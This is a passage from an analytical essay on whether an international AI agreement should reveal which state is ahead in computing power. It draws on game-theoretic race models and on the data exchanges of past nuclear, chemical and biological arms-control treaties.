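The map grid helps a little because the state has had to commit to which points are empty. If the other side's satellites spot suspicious activity, it can name the coordinates and ask the state to open that entry. If the entry describes the site, the state had already declared it, and inspectors can visit in due course. If the entry is marked empty, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection. The state can't quietly add the site to its list after the question arrives, so it has a reason to be honest from the start. But someone has to spot the site first, because checking 1,000 grid points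 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding a single secret site among 151,200 points.

Experience with nuclear inspections supports this concern. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The agency now has stronger powers, and Baker knows of no major failure where states have accepted them. The IAEA still relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to look.

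Asking about a site carries risks for both sides. The question shows the suspected state what its rival's satellites or spies can detect. Coe and Vaynman compare their trade-off to related research on this dilemma, in which a government that discloses evidence of cheating may make the next case harder to find. A rival could also ask about one location after another to map the real sites. Negotiators would probably have to limit questions, which would benefit a state with secret data centres.

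### A monitor who sees everything

States could instead rely on the kind of third-party monitor Coe and Vaynman describe, which would see the full figures but report only on compliance. The monitor could investigate anything odd without a new negotiation, check the largest sites first, and ask for the background information the Norwegian inspectors lacked.

The usual objection to third-party inspection is that inspectors may work for someone else, as Iraq believed they did. The Trilateral Initiative shows that states can be wary even of an inspectorate they helped to design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Washington and Moscow from helping other countries build nuclear weapons, and Shea explains that this duty extended to what they showed the IAEA. They therefore had to hide their weapon designs from the agency as well, and it accepted that its inspectors would have to work behind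 the information barrier.

An AI monitor wouldn't need weights or training methods to count chips, so that legal problem might not arise. But a disloyal inspector could reveal a country's standing more easily than a weapon design. Passing on a warhead design requires drawings and measurements, but an inspector could easily remember and repeat "about a million chips, mostly in three places". The monitor would also hold such figures for every member, making its staff an obvious target for each country's intelligence service.

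A one-word verdict creates its own difficulties. If the monitor announced that a state had cheated, the accused would deny it, and other governments would want to see the evidence before imposing penalties. But publishing the evidence could reveal what the arrangement was supposed to hide. If the monitor announced that everyone was complying, sceptics in each government could not check its work. And if it relied on intelligence tips to find undeclared sites, as the IAEA does, a government could accuse the monitor of following rivals' instructions.

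Some writers have hoped to replace the institution with "smart treaties", software that would detect a breach and carry out the penalty automatically. *Smart treaties* (2025) finds that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that the parties would still need a trusted third party to settle disputes. A program can check a committed figure against a limit, but it can't determine whether a blocked camera at a data centre was an accident.

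Governments could limit what any one person in the institution knows. Different teams might inspect different regions and enter their counts into a sealed system that adds them up, so no inspector would learn the national total. Governments might also recruit staff from countries with no large AI programme. This would make a leak less damaging, though an inspector who had visited the largest cluster could still report its size.

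## Whether knowing the gap makes a race safer

Hiding a state's standing makes a race safer only if a rival that knew the gap would act more dangerously than one that had to guess. Kreps expects a race to be calmer when states can see where they stand, while advocates of ambiguity expect states to rush if they learn that one is ahead. Game theorists have modelled how competitors choose between speed and safety when they know different amounts about each other.

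### When the best performer always wins

An early model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much to invest in safety, which slows it down. The team with the best performance wins for certain, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms everyone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model and apply it to two rival states. They compare three conditions:

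- Neither state knows how capable either of them is.
- Each state knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- Both states know both capabilities.

Capability is a number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Safety runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's safety is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Performance is capability minus safety, so a state that goes from full safety to none gains 1 unit. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. A safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the state minds losing.

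If the best performer always wins, the formulas are simple. States that know nothing choose a safety level of μ/2η. A state that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(1 + η). When both know everything, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by η, and the follower's is 1 − η times that. Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. With η at 0.9, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

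| Range of capability (μ) | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. A state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. If it learns that it is weak, it cuts corners to try to beat a stronger rival. If both states learn that they are close in capability, the stronger one cuts corners as well.

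According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that when enmity is high, the race is more dangerous if everyone's capability is public. The bottom row matches this finding, but in the top row, where capabilities vary by no more than a state can gain by dropping its precautions, full disclosure is slightly safer than private knowledge. So even if the best performer always wins, whether disclosure makes the race safer depends on how far apart the rivals' capabilities could be.

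### When the weaker side can win

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it unrealistic that the best performer always wins, because research involves luck. In their version, a state whose performance is ahead by some amount wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

The number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one.

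With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, they find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. But the advantage of secrecy doesn't keep growing as m increases. In the middle row of the table, which uses the same μ and η, the two conditions are equally safe.

To see why the gap matters, suppose two states know they are exactly equal, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them raises its safety by 0.01, its payoff rises by 0.005, because it wins half the time. But its chance of winning falls by 0.01 × m/4, and each win it loses costs it η times the safety level they share. The gain and the loss balance when

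safety = 2 / (ηm).

With η at 0.9, that is 0.44 if m is 5 and only 0.11 if m is 20. In a decisive race between equals, even a small precaution greatly lowers a state's chance of winning, so neither takes many.

The same reasoning gives the choices of unequal states that know the gap. These figures are calculated from the model's payoffs, again with an η of 0.9.

| Capability gap | Safety at m = 5 (leader / follower) | Chance of disaster | Safety at m = 20 (leader / follower) | Chance of disaster |
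|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 56% | 0.11 / 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 / 0.39 | 53% | 0.23 / 0.09 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 41% | 0.50 / 0.11 | 54% |
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.34 | 10% | 1.00 / 0.15 | 4% |

Disclosure makes the race safer when the two states find they are far apart, and more dangerous when they find they are close. High decisiveness strengthens both effects, but on balance it makes secrecy safer than disclosure, because small gaps are more common than large ones in this model. If μ is 1.44, the states are within 0.2 of each other about 26% of the time and more than 1 apart only about 9% of the time.

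Leaders also give up most of their lead for safety. At m = 20, a state with a capability lead of 0.2 takes extra precautions that reduce its performance lead to about 0.06, so it wins only 77% of the time.

When decisiveness is low, the main danger comes from a state that knows it is weak and can't see how capable its rival is. It assumes it is behind and cuts corners on safety, though the rival may be just as weak. Public knowledge of both states' capabilities prevents that mistake, and even close rivals have little reason to give up safety when the outcome depends so much on luck.

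The comparison fits some real situations badly. Under private knowledge, a state in the model knows only the range of its rival's possible capabilities. Real governments start with some idea of the gap, so revealing it would do the most harm when two states were close but each had thought the gap was wide.

### The follower stays dangerous

In the table, almost all the extra safety at a large gap comes from the leader. At m = 20, the follower's safety rises only from 0.11 when the states are level to 0.15 when it is a full unit behind. Its low safety adds little risk at that distance because it rarely wins, and in the basic model only the winner's technology can cause a disaster.

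That assumption is doubtful for AI, since a laboratory that finishes second could still lose control of a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's safety also affects the risk of disaster, for example because both sides run risky tests. If the loser's safety counted as much as the winner's, and both sides made the same choices as in the table, the chance of disaster at a gap of 1 and an m of 20 would be about 42% instead of 4%.

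In their simulations, the states can also change their choices. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows, whatever the states know. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. A wide gap is therefore reassuring only if the follower can't do much harm. An agreement that published the gap would also need to make the follower careful, for example through a safety rule for both sides.

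### Is AI a decisive race?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when researchers are confident about how effort turns into results, as when improving an existing technology. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and funding and secrecy increased.

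If AI follows this pattern, m would be low while laboratories were looking for methods that work, and high once they only needed to scale up a known method. Disclosure that helped early in the race could become harmful near the end. Negotiators could give declarations an expiry date, but they would have to agree on when the race had become decisive, and a state that was behind might not want to admit that the race had reached that point.

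Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private knowledge** | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public knowledge** | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The space race fits the model best. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public in October 1957, and the United States, which had been in no hurry, launched its own satellite less than four months later. The missile gap fits poorly because Washington thought it was behind when it was ahead, and states in the model don't make mistakes about their own position. None of the cases measures safety directly. A government that builds more missiles is spending more, but it isn't necessarily taking fewer precautions with each one. The table has only one case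 in each box, chosen by the people who built the model, so it illustrates the theory but can't test it.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

In these models, each state chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. Under an agreement to slow down, however, each side would watch the other and speed up if the other cheated. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each learns what the other is doing.

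In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but the further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where the risk of continuing would outweigh the extra profit if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm can safely stop first at that point because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

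If the news is too slow, the firms may race forever, making disaster certain. A firm that stopped would lose ground until its rival noticed, and the rival would keep adding to the danger. But the firms can avoid endless racing even when news is very slow. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, continued racing would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average, yet news can take up to 15 units on average to arrive. With a 15-unit average delay, the rival would have only about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster struck, but stopping would still be worthwhile because permanent safety is worth so much more than a short race.

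If the hazard in that example fell from 1 to 0.6, news would have to arrive within about 7 units. Firms with less to fear from a disaster need faster monitoring. They might still stop when news is slow, because endless racing is only the worst of several outcomes in which neither firm could gain by changing course alone.

Faster monitoring can also make matters worse for a while. This happens when each firm suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances. Suppose a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the same example, with the hazard back at 1, the effect of monitoring is as follows:

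- If news takes somewhat more than 2.3 units on average, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day. Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped would take too long.
- If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof becomes attractive. Each firm waits for the other, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than about 0.6 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

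In an AI agreement, a modest improvement in inspection could therefore weaken a simultaneous pause without yet being good enough to support one side pausing first. But this result is about firms that deeply distrust each other, and its numbers were chosen for illustration.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, which reveals little beyond whether the rival is complying. The two firms start level and advance at the same speed, so neither has a lead to hide. The results therefore support quick checks on whether a rival has paused, but not publishing who is ahead.

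### Hidden models

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to the question of who is ahead. The two firms can now change speed at any time. Research and institutions steadily raise the level of capability that is safe, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm goes above that level. Pacing means both firms advance exactly as fast as that level rises.

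AI companies usually have more capable models internally than they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new model only after a fixed lag, when its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival races in response.

Whether pacing lasts depends on the hazard as well as the lag. If the hazard is low, pacing fails however quickly models become visible, because racing is more profitable. If the hazard is high enough, pacing can last whatever the lag. Between these levels, pacing works only if the lag is short.

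One version of the model has a constant hazard above the safe level. With profit, discounting and safety-growth figures from one of the paper's examples, the middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1. The longest lag at which pacing can be sustained is then about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9, so the more dangerous technology allows a lag about seven times as long. Mutual racing remains possible at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

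Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Their conclusion is the best theoretical support for openness about unreleased models. But the evaluator may not need to publish each model's capability, because the rival only needs to know whether the firm has kept to the agreed pace.

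In this arrangement, both firms are supposed to be exactly at the safe level, so a report that a firm is complying also reveals its standing. A ceiling, such as a ban on large training runs, would hide more, but it is unclear from the model whether firms would comply with one if they couldn't see the gap.

In the basic version without a lag, a leader that is not too far ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and then they pace together. A leader that is far above the safe level may prefer to race forever, so the size of the gap can determine whether a bargain is possible.

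### What information can't fix

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a different cause of danger, the number of firms and their resources. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a static model, in which firms decide only once. It can't show what slow monitoring would do, but it suggests that rivals could race dangerously even if none of them was mistaken about who was ahead.

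*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up three laboratories. In an illustrative calculation, the competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. The calculation assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in the first case, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and gives a chance of about 4% in the second. These results depend heavily on their inputs.

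Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they published all their capability findings at once, because nobody can get ahead when everyone has the same methods. But sharing their methods is a much greater sacrifice than disclosing the lead. Gan notes that in practice releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

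### An experiment with visible positions

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers and had each play a company developing a new technology. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

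The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units. But winners, and players who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data didn't support those predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to explore what else might explain the players' choices.

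The clearest sign was that players responded to each other. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This result was statistically significant in both full models, one of which accounted for the player's first move.

The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players tended to choose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead and more often when they were further behind. This effect was only just significant in the model that included the first move (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the rival had chosen Safe, the estimates point slightly the other way: players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. These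 analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would have to reproduce the results before anyone relied on them.

The experiment also doesn't test disclosure, because players in every version could see each other's progress, last choice, earnings and accumulated risk. Only the maximum risk varied. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour. They may be right, but if players copy the unsafe choices they see, hiding those choices might help too. Copying can also spread caution. Of four simple strategies the researchers analysed, the only stable one at a maximum risk of 90% was to start Safe and then copy the rival.

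A proper test would hide the rival's position from some pairs and show it to others. Hiding the score alone wouldn't be enough in this game. Both players start level and each Unsafe choice is worth an extra half step, so anyone who sees all the rival's choices can calculate the gap exactly. The experimenters would have to give each player a secret head start to show whether a rival was behaving safely without showing who was ahead.

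## What past arms agreements made states reveal

Arms agreements offer evidence of what real governments, rather than volunteers in a game, will disclose. Some agreements left each side to count the other's weapons, while others required each side to report its own. Between 1963 and 2011, Washington and Moscow went from exchanging nothing to telling each other how many warheads they kept at each missile base, but by 2026 they were exchanging nothing again. The agreements differ in too many ways for a clean test, but they show what governments have been willing to tell a rival about their standing.

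### Counting without being told

The test-ban talks of 1963 broke down over inspections that would have revealed almost nothing about who was ahead. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. On each visit, a team would have gone to the site of a suspicious tremor and looked for signs of an underground explosion. It would not have counted bombs or toured factories. But Moscow feared that foreigners travelling through a closed country would spy on whatever else they passed.

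That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The parties exchanged no data, because each could detect such tests with its own sensors. Underground testing continued for decades. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. Its protocol required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of a few explosions, so that the other could calibrate its seismographs. The treaty came into force only in 1990.

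Scientists made more progress than diplomats. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network is running and, according to Baker, has 300 stations that pick up sound waves and airborne particles. A seismograph can detect an explosion and roughly measure its size, but it can't count a country's weapons. Monitors therefore became much better at catching forbidden tests without learning much more about which country was ahead.

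The SALT I agreements of 1972 did concern which side was ahead, since they limited the missiles themselves. The interim agreement on offensive weapons forbade both sides to start building more fixed ICBM launchers but did not state how many either side had. American negotiators used their own estimates, 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators did not give figures for their forces, and one of their generals reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues.

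The agreement could work without figures because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal their own launchers, so the Soviet Union revealed how many launchers it had by leaving them in view. Coe and Vaynman compare this with a similar freeze that the United States proposed in 1964, which failed. They conclude that satellite surveillance explains the different outcomes, since a freeze in 1964 would still have needed inspectors.

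### The first exchanges of figures

SALT II, signed in June 1979, came with an agreed database. Each side stated its numbers as of 1 November 1978 and again on the day of signing.

| | United States, 1978 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1978 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Those for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
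| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Those for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |

When the Soviet Union handed over its launcher counts for the SALT II treaty, its chief negotiator reportedly remarked that doing so had undone 400 years of Russian history. Washington learned little from the counts, which left out the missiles' location and accuracy. They were useful mainly because both governments now agreed on what counted as a launcher and how many there were, so neither could later dispute the starting point. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never approved the treaty.

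The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could easily lose. The two sides exchanged:

- the number of missiles and launchers of each type, both deployed and in storage
- the location of every base, factory, storage site and repair shop, with a site diagram
- photographs of each type of missile, with its dimensions and weight

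American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Washington later dropped the demand because the same right would have let Soviet inspectors into American plants that made stealth aircraft and radar. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended having no inspections at all. The final treaty limited inspectors to declared sites, with permanent monitoring at one missile plant in each country.

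At the Soviet plant, inspectors had to detect banned missiles without studying the permitted ones made there. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of permitted missiles. Inspectors also had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked alike from outside but carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how they did this by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off.

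These devices protected the design of Soviet missiles but did not hide how many there were. The declarations and the later destruction of the missiles showed that the Soviet Union had more than twice as many as the United States. It destroyed 1,846, and the United States destroyed 846. Moscow could accept this disclosure more easily because the missiles would soon be gone. An AI agreement that let each side keep its chips would require them to give up secrecy for longer, because the declared totals would still reflect their real strength.

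### START and New START

START I, signed in 1991, extended this openness to the long-range missiles that both countries meant to keep. Under the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*, each side had to report a change in its forces within five days, giving the date, the number, type and location of the items, and the unique identifier of any mobile ICBM. The rules, in a copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, also required geographic coordinates for individual silos and launch control centres, which an attacker would need. START I also let inspectors watch certain missile factories around the clock, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

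The parties to START I also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry came closer to revealing techniques than anything else they disclosed, because it shows how a missile performs. The negotiators wanted it because the treaty limited the weight that missiles could carry, which can't be determined from a photograph of a silo.

The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) reproduces an annex in which each party agreed not to publish the contents of the notices, apart from listed exceptions. These rules kept the data from the public and third countries, but the rival government received nearly all of it. People who want an AI agreement to hide who is ahead need to keep that information from the rival.

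New START replaced START I in 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists what each side had to declare about its warheads twice a year:

- the total that counted towards the limit of 1,550
- the number on deployed ICBMs, and the number on deployed submarine missiles
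- the number at each ICBM base and each submarine base

The parties also kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons. When a missile went in or out of its launcher, its owner notified the other side within five days. The official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says that each side also gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which helped the other side's satellites follow it. Sharing telemetry became a gesture of openness, limited to an agreed number of launches each year, at most five.

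Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles. When inspectors arrived at one of these bases, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried. They then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors picked at random, ten checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one false declaration.

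The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes New START's checks as less costly and complex than START I's, and inspectors no longer lived outside missile factories. But the newer treaty revealed more about each side's relative strength in one respect. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever an individual missile carried, while New START required the actual number. A rival could therefore learn how heavily the other side had loaded its missiles, rather than roughly what they were built to carry.

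Even this count treated each bomber as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. It also left out warheads in storage. Governments can limit what a declaration reveals by choosing to count something that fits the rule but only loosely measures strength.

The United States and Russia both published their main totals every six months, and the United States also published a breakdown of its own forces. Figures for individual bases stayed confidential. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that the two governments released updated totals on 1 March 2022, days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

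### What happened when the data stopped

Russia halted inspections in August 2022. In February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, and it stopped sending data and notices. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but withheld its own data in return, starting with the update due that March, and its notices from June. It still published its three main totals in May, which suggests that it did not consider those numbers very sensitive.

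The suspension roughly shows how much the exchange had added to what intelligence agencies could see. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. It thought Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this assessment relied on national technical means because there were no inspections.

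After nearly two years without data, Washington still knew Russia's standing well. It could no longer tell whether Russia had exactly 1,550 warheads or a few more, which mattered for judging compliance but hardly at all for judging who was ahead. The comparison makes satellites look somewhat better than they are, because American analysts were updating a baseline that Russia had supplied for 11 years, with inspectors checking it for most of that time. Without a new baseline, their estimates will presumably get worse.

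In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year. Trump called the idea good, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Foreign Minister Lavrov said a few days later that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side has to provide data to support such a promise.

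On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks after meeting in Shenzhen. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the statement set no timetable for the dialogue.

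### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

Unlike missiles, many of the chemicals that go into weapons have civilian uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary industry as well as arsenals. Members had to declare the location, quantity and contents of any chemical weapons they held, and then destroy them. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. As with the INF Treaty, these figures were for weapons due to be destroyed.

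The rules for industry are more useful as a model for AI, because the plants stay in business. A company that makes chemicals on the convention's third list, which have large civilian markets, does not have to give its exact output. Its government reports which of these ranges the plant falls into:

- 30 to 200 tonnes a year
- 200 to 1,000 tonnes
- 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes
- 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes
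- more than 100,000 tonnes

The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which may ask only for the minimum it needs. Members decide how sensitive their information is, and staff see it only if their work requires it. A special commission handles disputes over leaks. Under these rules, a competitor's government can't simply look up a plant's production.

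The convention also allows a member to demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Under managed access, which makes this tolerable, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, which protects the recipe for anything else in the samples. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to chemical weapons.

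These rules clearly reassured governments about their secrets, since 193 states joined. It is less clear how managed access would fare against a determined cheat, because no member had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. The OPCW's routine work has been effective at destroying what states declared. Wasil and colleagues describe the main failure, Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining and did not fully comply with the inspectors.

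Negotiators tried to give the Biological Weapons Convention similar machinery. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. By 2001, after six years of talks, the chairman had a draft protocol under which states would have declared:

- their biological defence programmes and the main sites involved
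- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and some of those one level down
- plants that made vaccines
- certain work with listed germs and toxins

A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations, with managed access throughout.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said that no rewording would make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol would endanger trade secrets and national security without making cheating much easier to detect. Daley also cites disputes about biological defence and export controls as causes. In September 2001 the American press revealed that the government had been running secret biological defence projects, including one to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, so American officials did have something to protect. Even declaring which germs a defence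 laboratory works on could expose a weakness, because the list suggests which ones the country can't yet defend against.

Washington thought the visits were too intrusive to be safe and too weak to be useful. These two complaints closely fit Coe and Vaynman's model of a case where the least monitoring that would be useful is more than the most that would be safe. But the Bush administration disliked several other arms agreements at the time, so it might have rejected a better draft too.

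### Why states agreed to reveal so much

States might have disclosed their relative strength because satellites had already revealed it, because they were nearly equal and had little to lose, or because negotiators had limited inspections enough to make them safe.

| Agreement | Could outsiders already see most of it? | Were the main parties roughly level? | Had negotiators narrowed inspection? |
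|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Yes | Yes | There was none |
| INF | Deployed missiles only | No | Yes |
| START I | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| New START | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical convention | No | No | Yes |
| Biological protocol (rejected) | No | No | Yes |

The satellite explanation works best for SALT and New START. Declaring a number reveals little if the other side can already count the silos, and American assessments made after 2023 show that the New START exchange had added little to what the United States could learn on its own. The explanation is weaker for the INF Treaty, because satellites could not count spare missiles inside storage buildings, and it fails for chemical weapons, because satellites could not measure the contents of a bunker. But both of those agreements abolished the weapons they covered, so the figures soon lost their military value. No government in these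 cases gave an exact count of important weapons it intended to keep unless its rival could already make a good estimate.

Rough equality helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach agreements. Under SALT II the Soviet Union had more missiles, and the United States had more bombers and warheads, so each could claim to be ahead in something. China gives inequality as its reason for staying out. The day New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China's forces were nowhere near the American and Russian level and that it would not join disarmament talks for now. According to Trump, as reported by the Arms Control Association, China has said it would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* cites a Pentagon estimate that China has a little over 600 warheads.

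But equality between states was neither necessary nor enough for disclosure. Russia was level with the United States when it stopped sending data in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to members with giant chemical industries and members with almost none. Equality seems to matter mainly when rivals limit weapons they will keep pointed at each other. An AI agreement between the United States and China would be of that kind.

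Negotiators narrowed the inspections in every successful case that had them. The INF talks show this most directly, since Washington would not have accepted its own original proposal. Yet the negotiators mostly protected technique, such as warhead shapes, factory processes and the contents of a chemical sample. They did not try to hide how many missiles each side had, because the treaties limited that number. The chemical convention's output ranges are the clearest exception. This history therefore gives some reason to think a laboratory could keep its training methods from inspectors, but it offers little precedent for hiding the size of a cluster from a rival.

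Governments also became more open gradually. Baker observes that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before risking inspections of long-range ones. That suggests starting an AI agreement with something less sensitive than the largest training clusters. The nuclear process was slow, however, taking 19 years to get from SALT I to START I.

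### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas the state of the art in AI may change during negotiations. The INF negotiations took seven years, with a long break in the middle. Even an ambitious compute threshold proposed at the start of such talks could be irrelevant by the end.

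Rapid growth in computing power would also make each later declaration go out of date quickly. In the seven and a half months between the two SALT II statements, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers did not change. If a country's AI computing power doubled every nine months, it would grow by 78% over the same interval. At the end of 2024, the last Russian figures under New START were 27 months old, and the State Department was still confident that nothing large had changed. In 27 months, the country in this example would go from 100,000 chips to the equivalent of 800,000.

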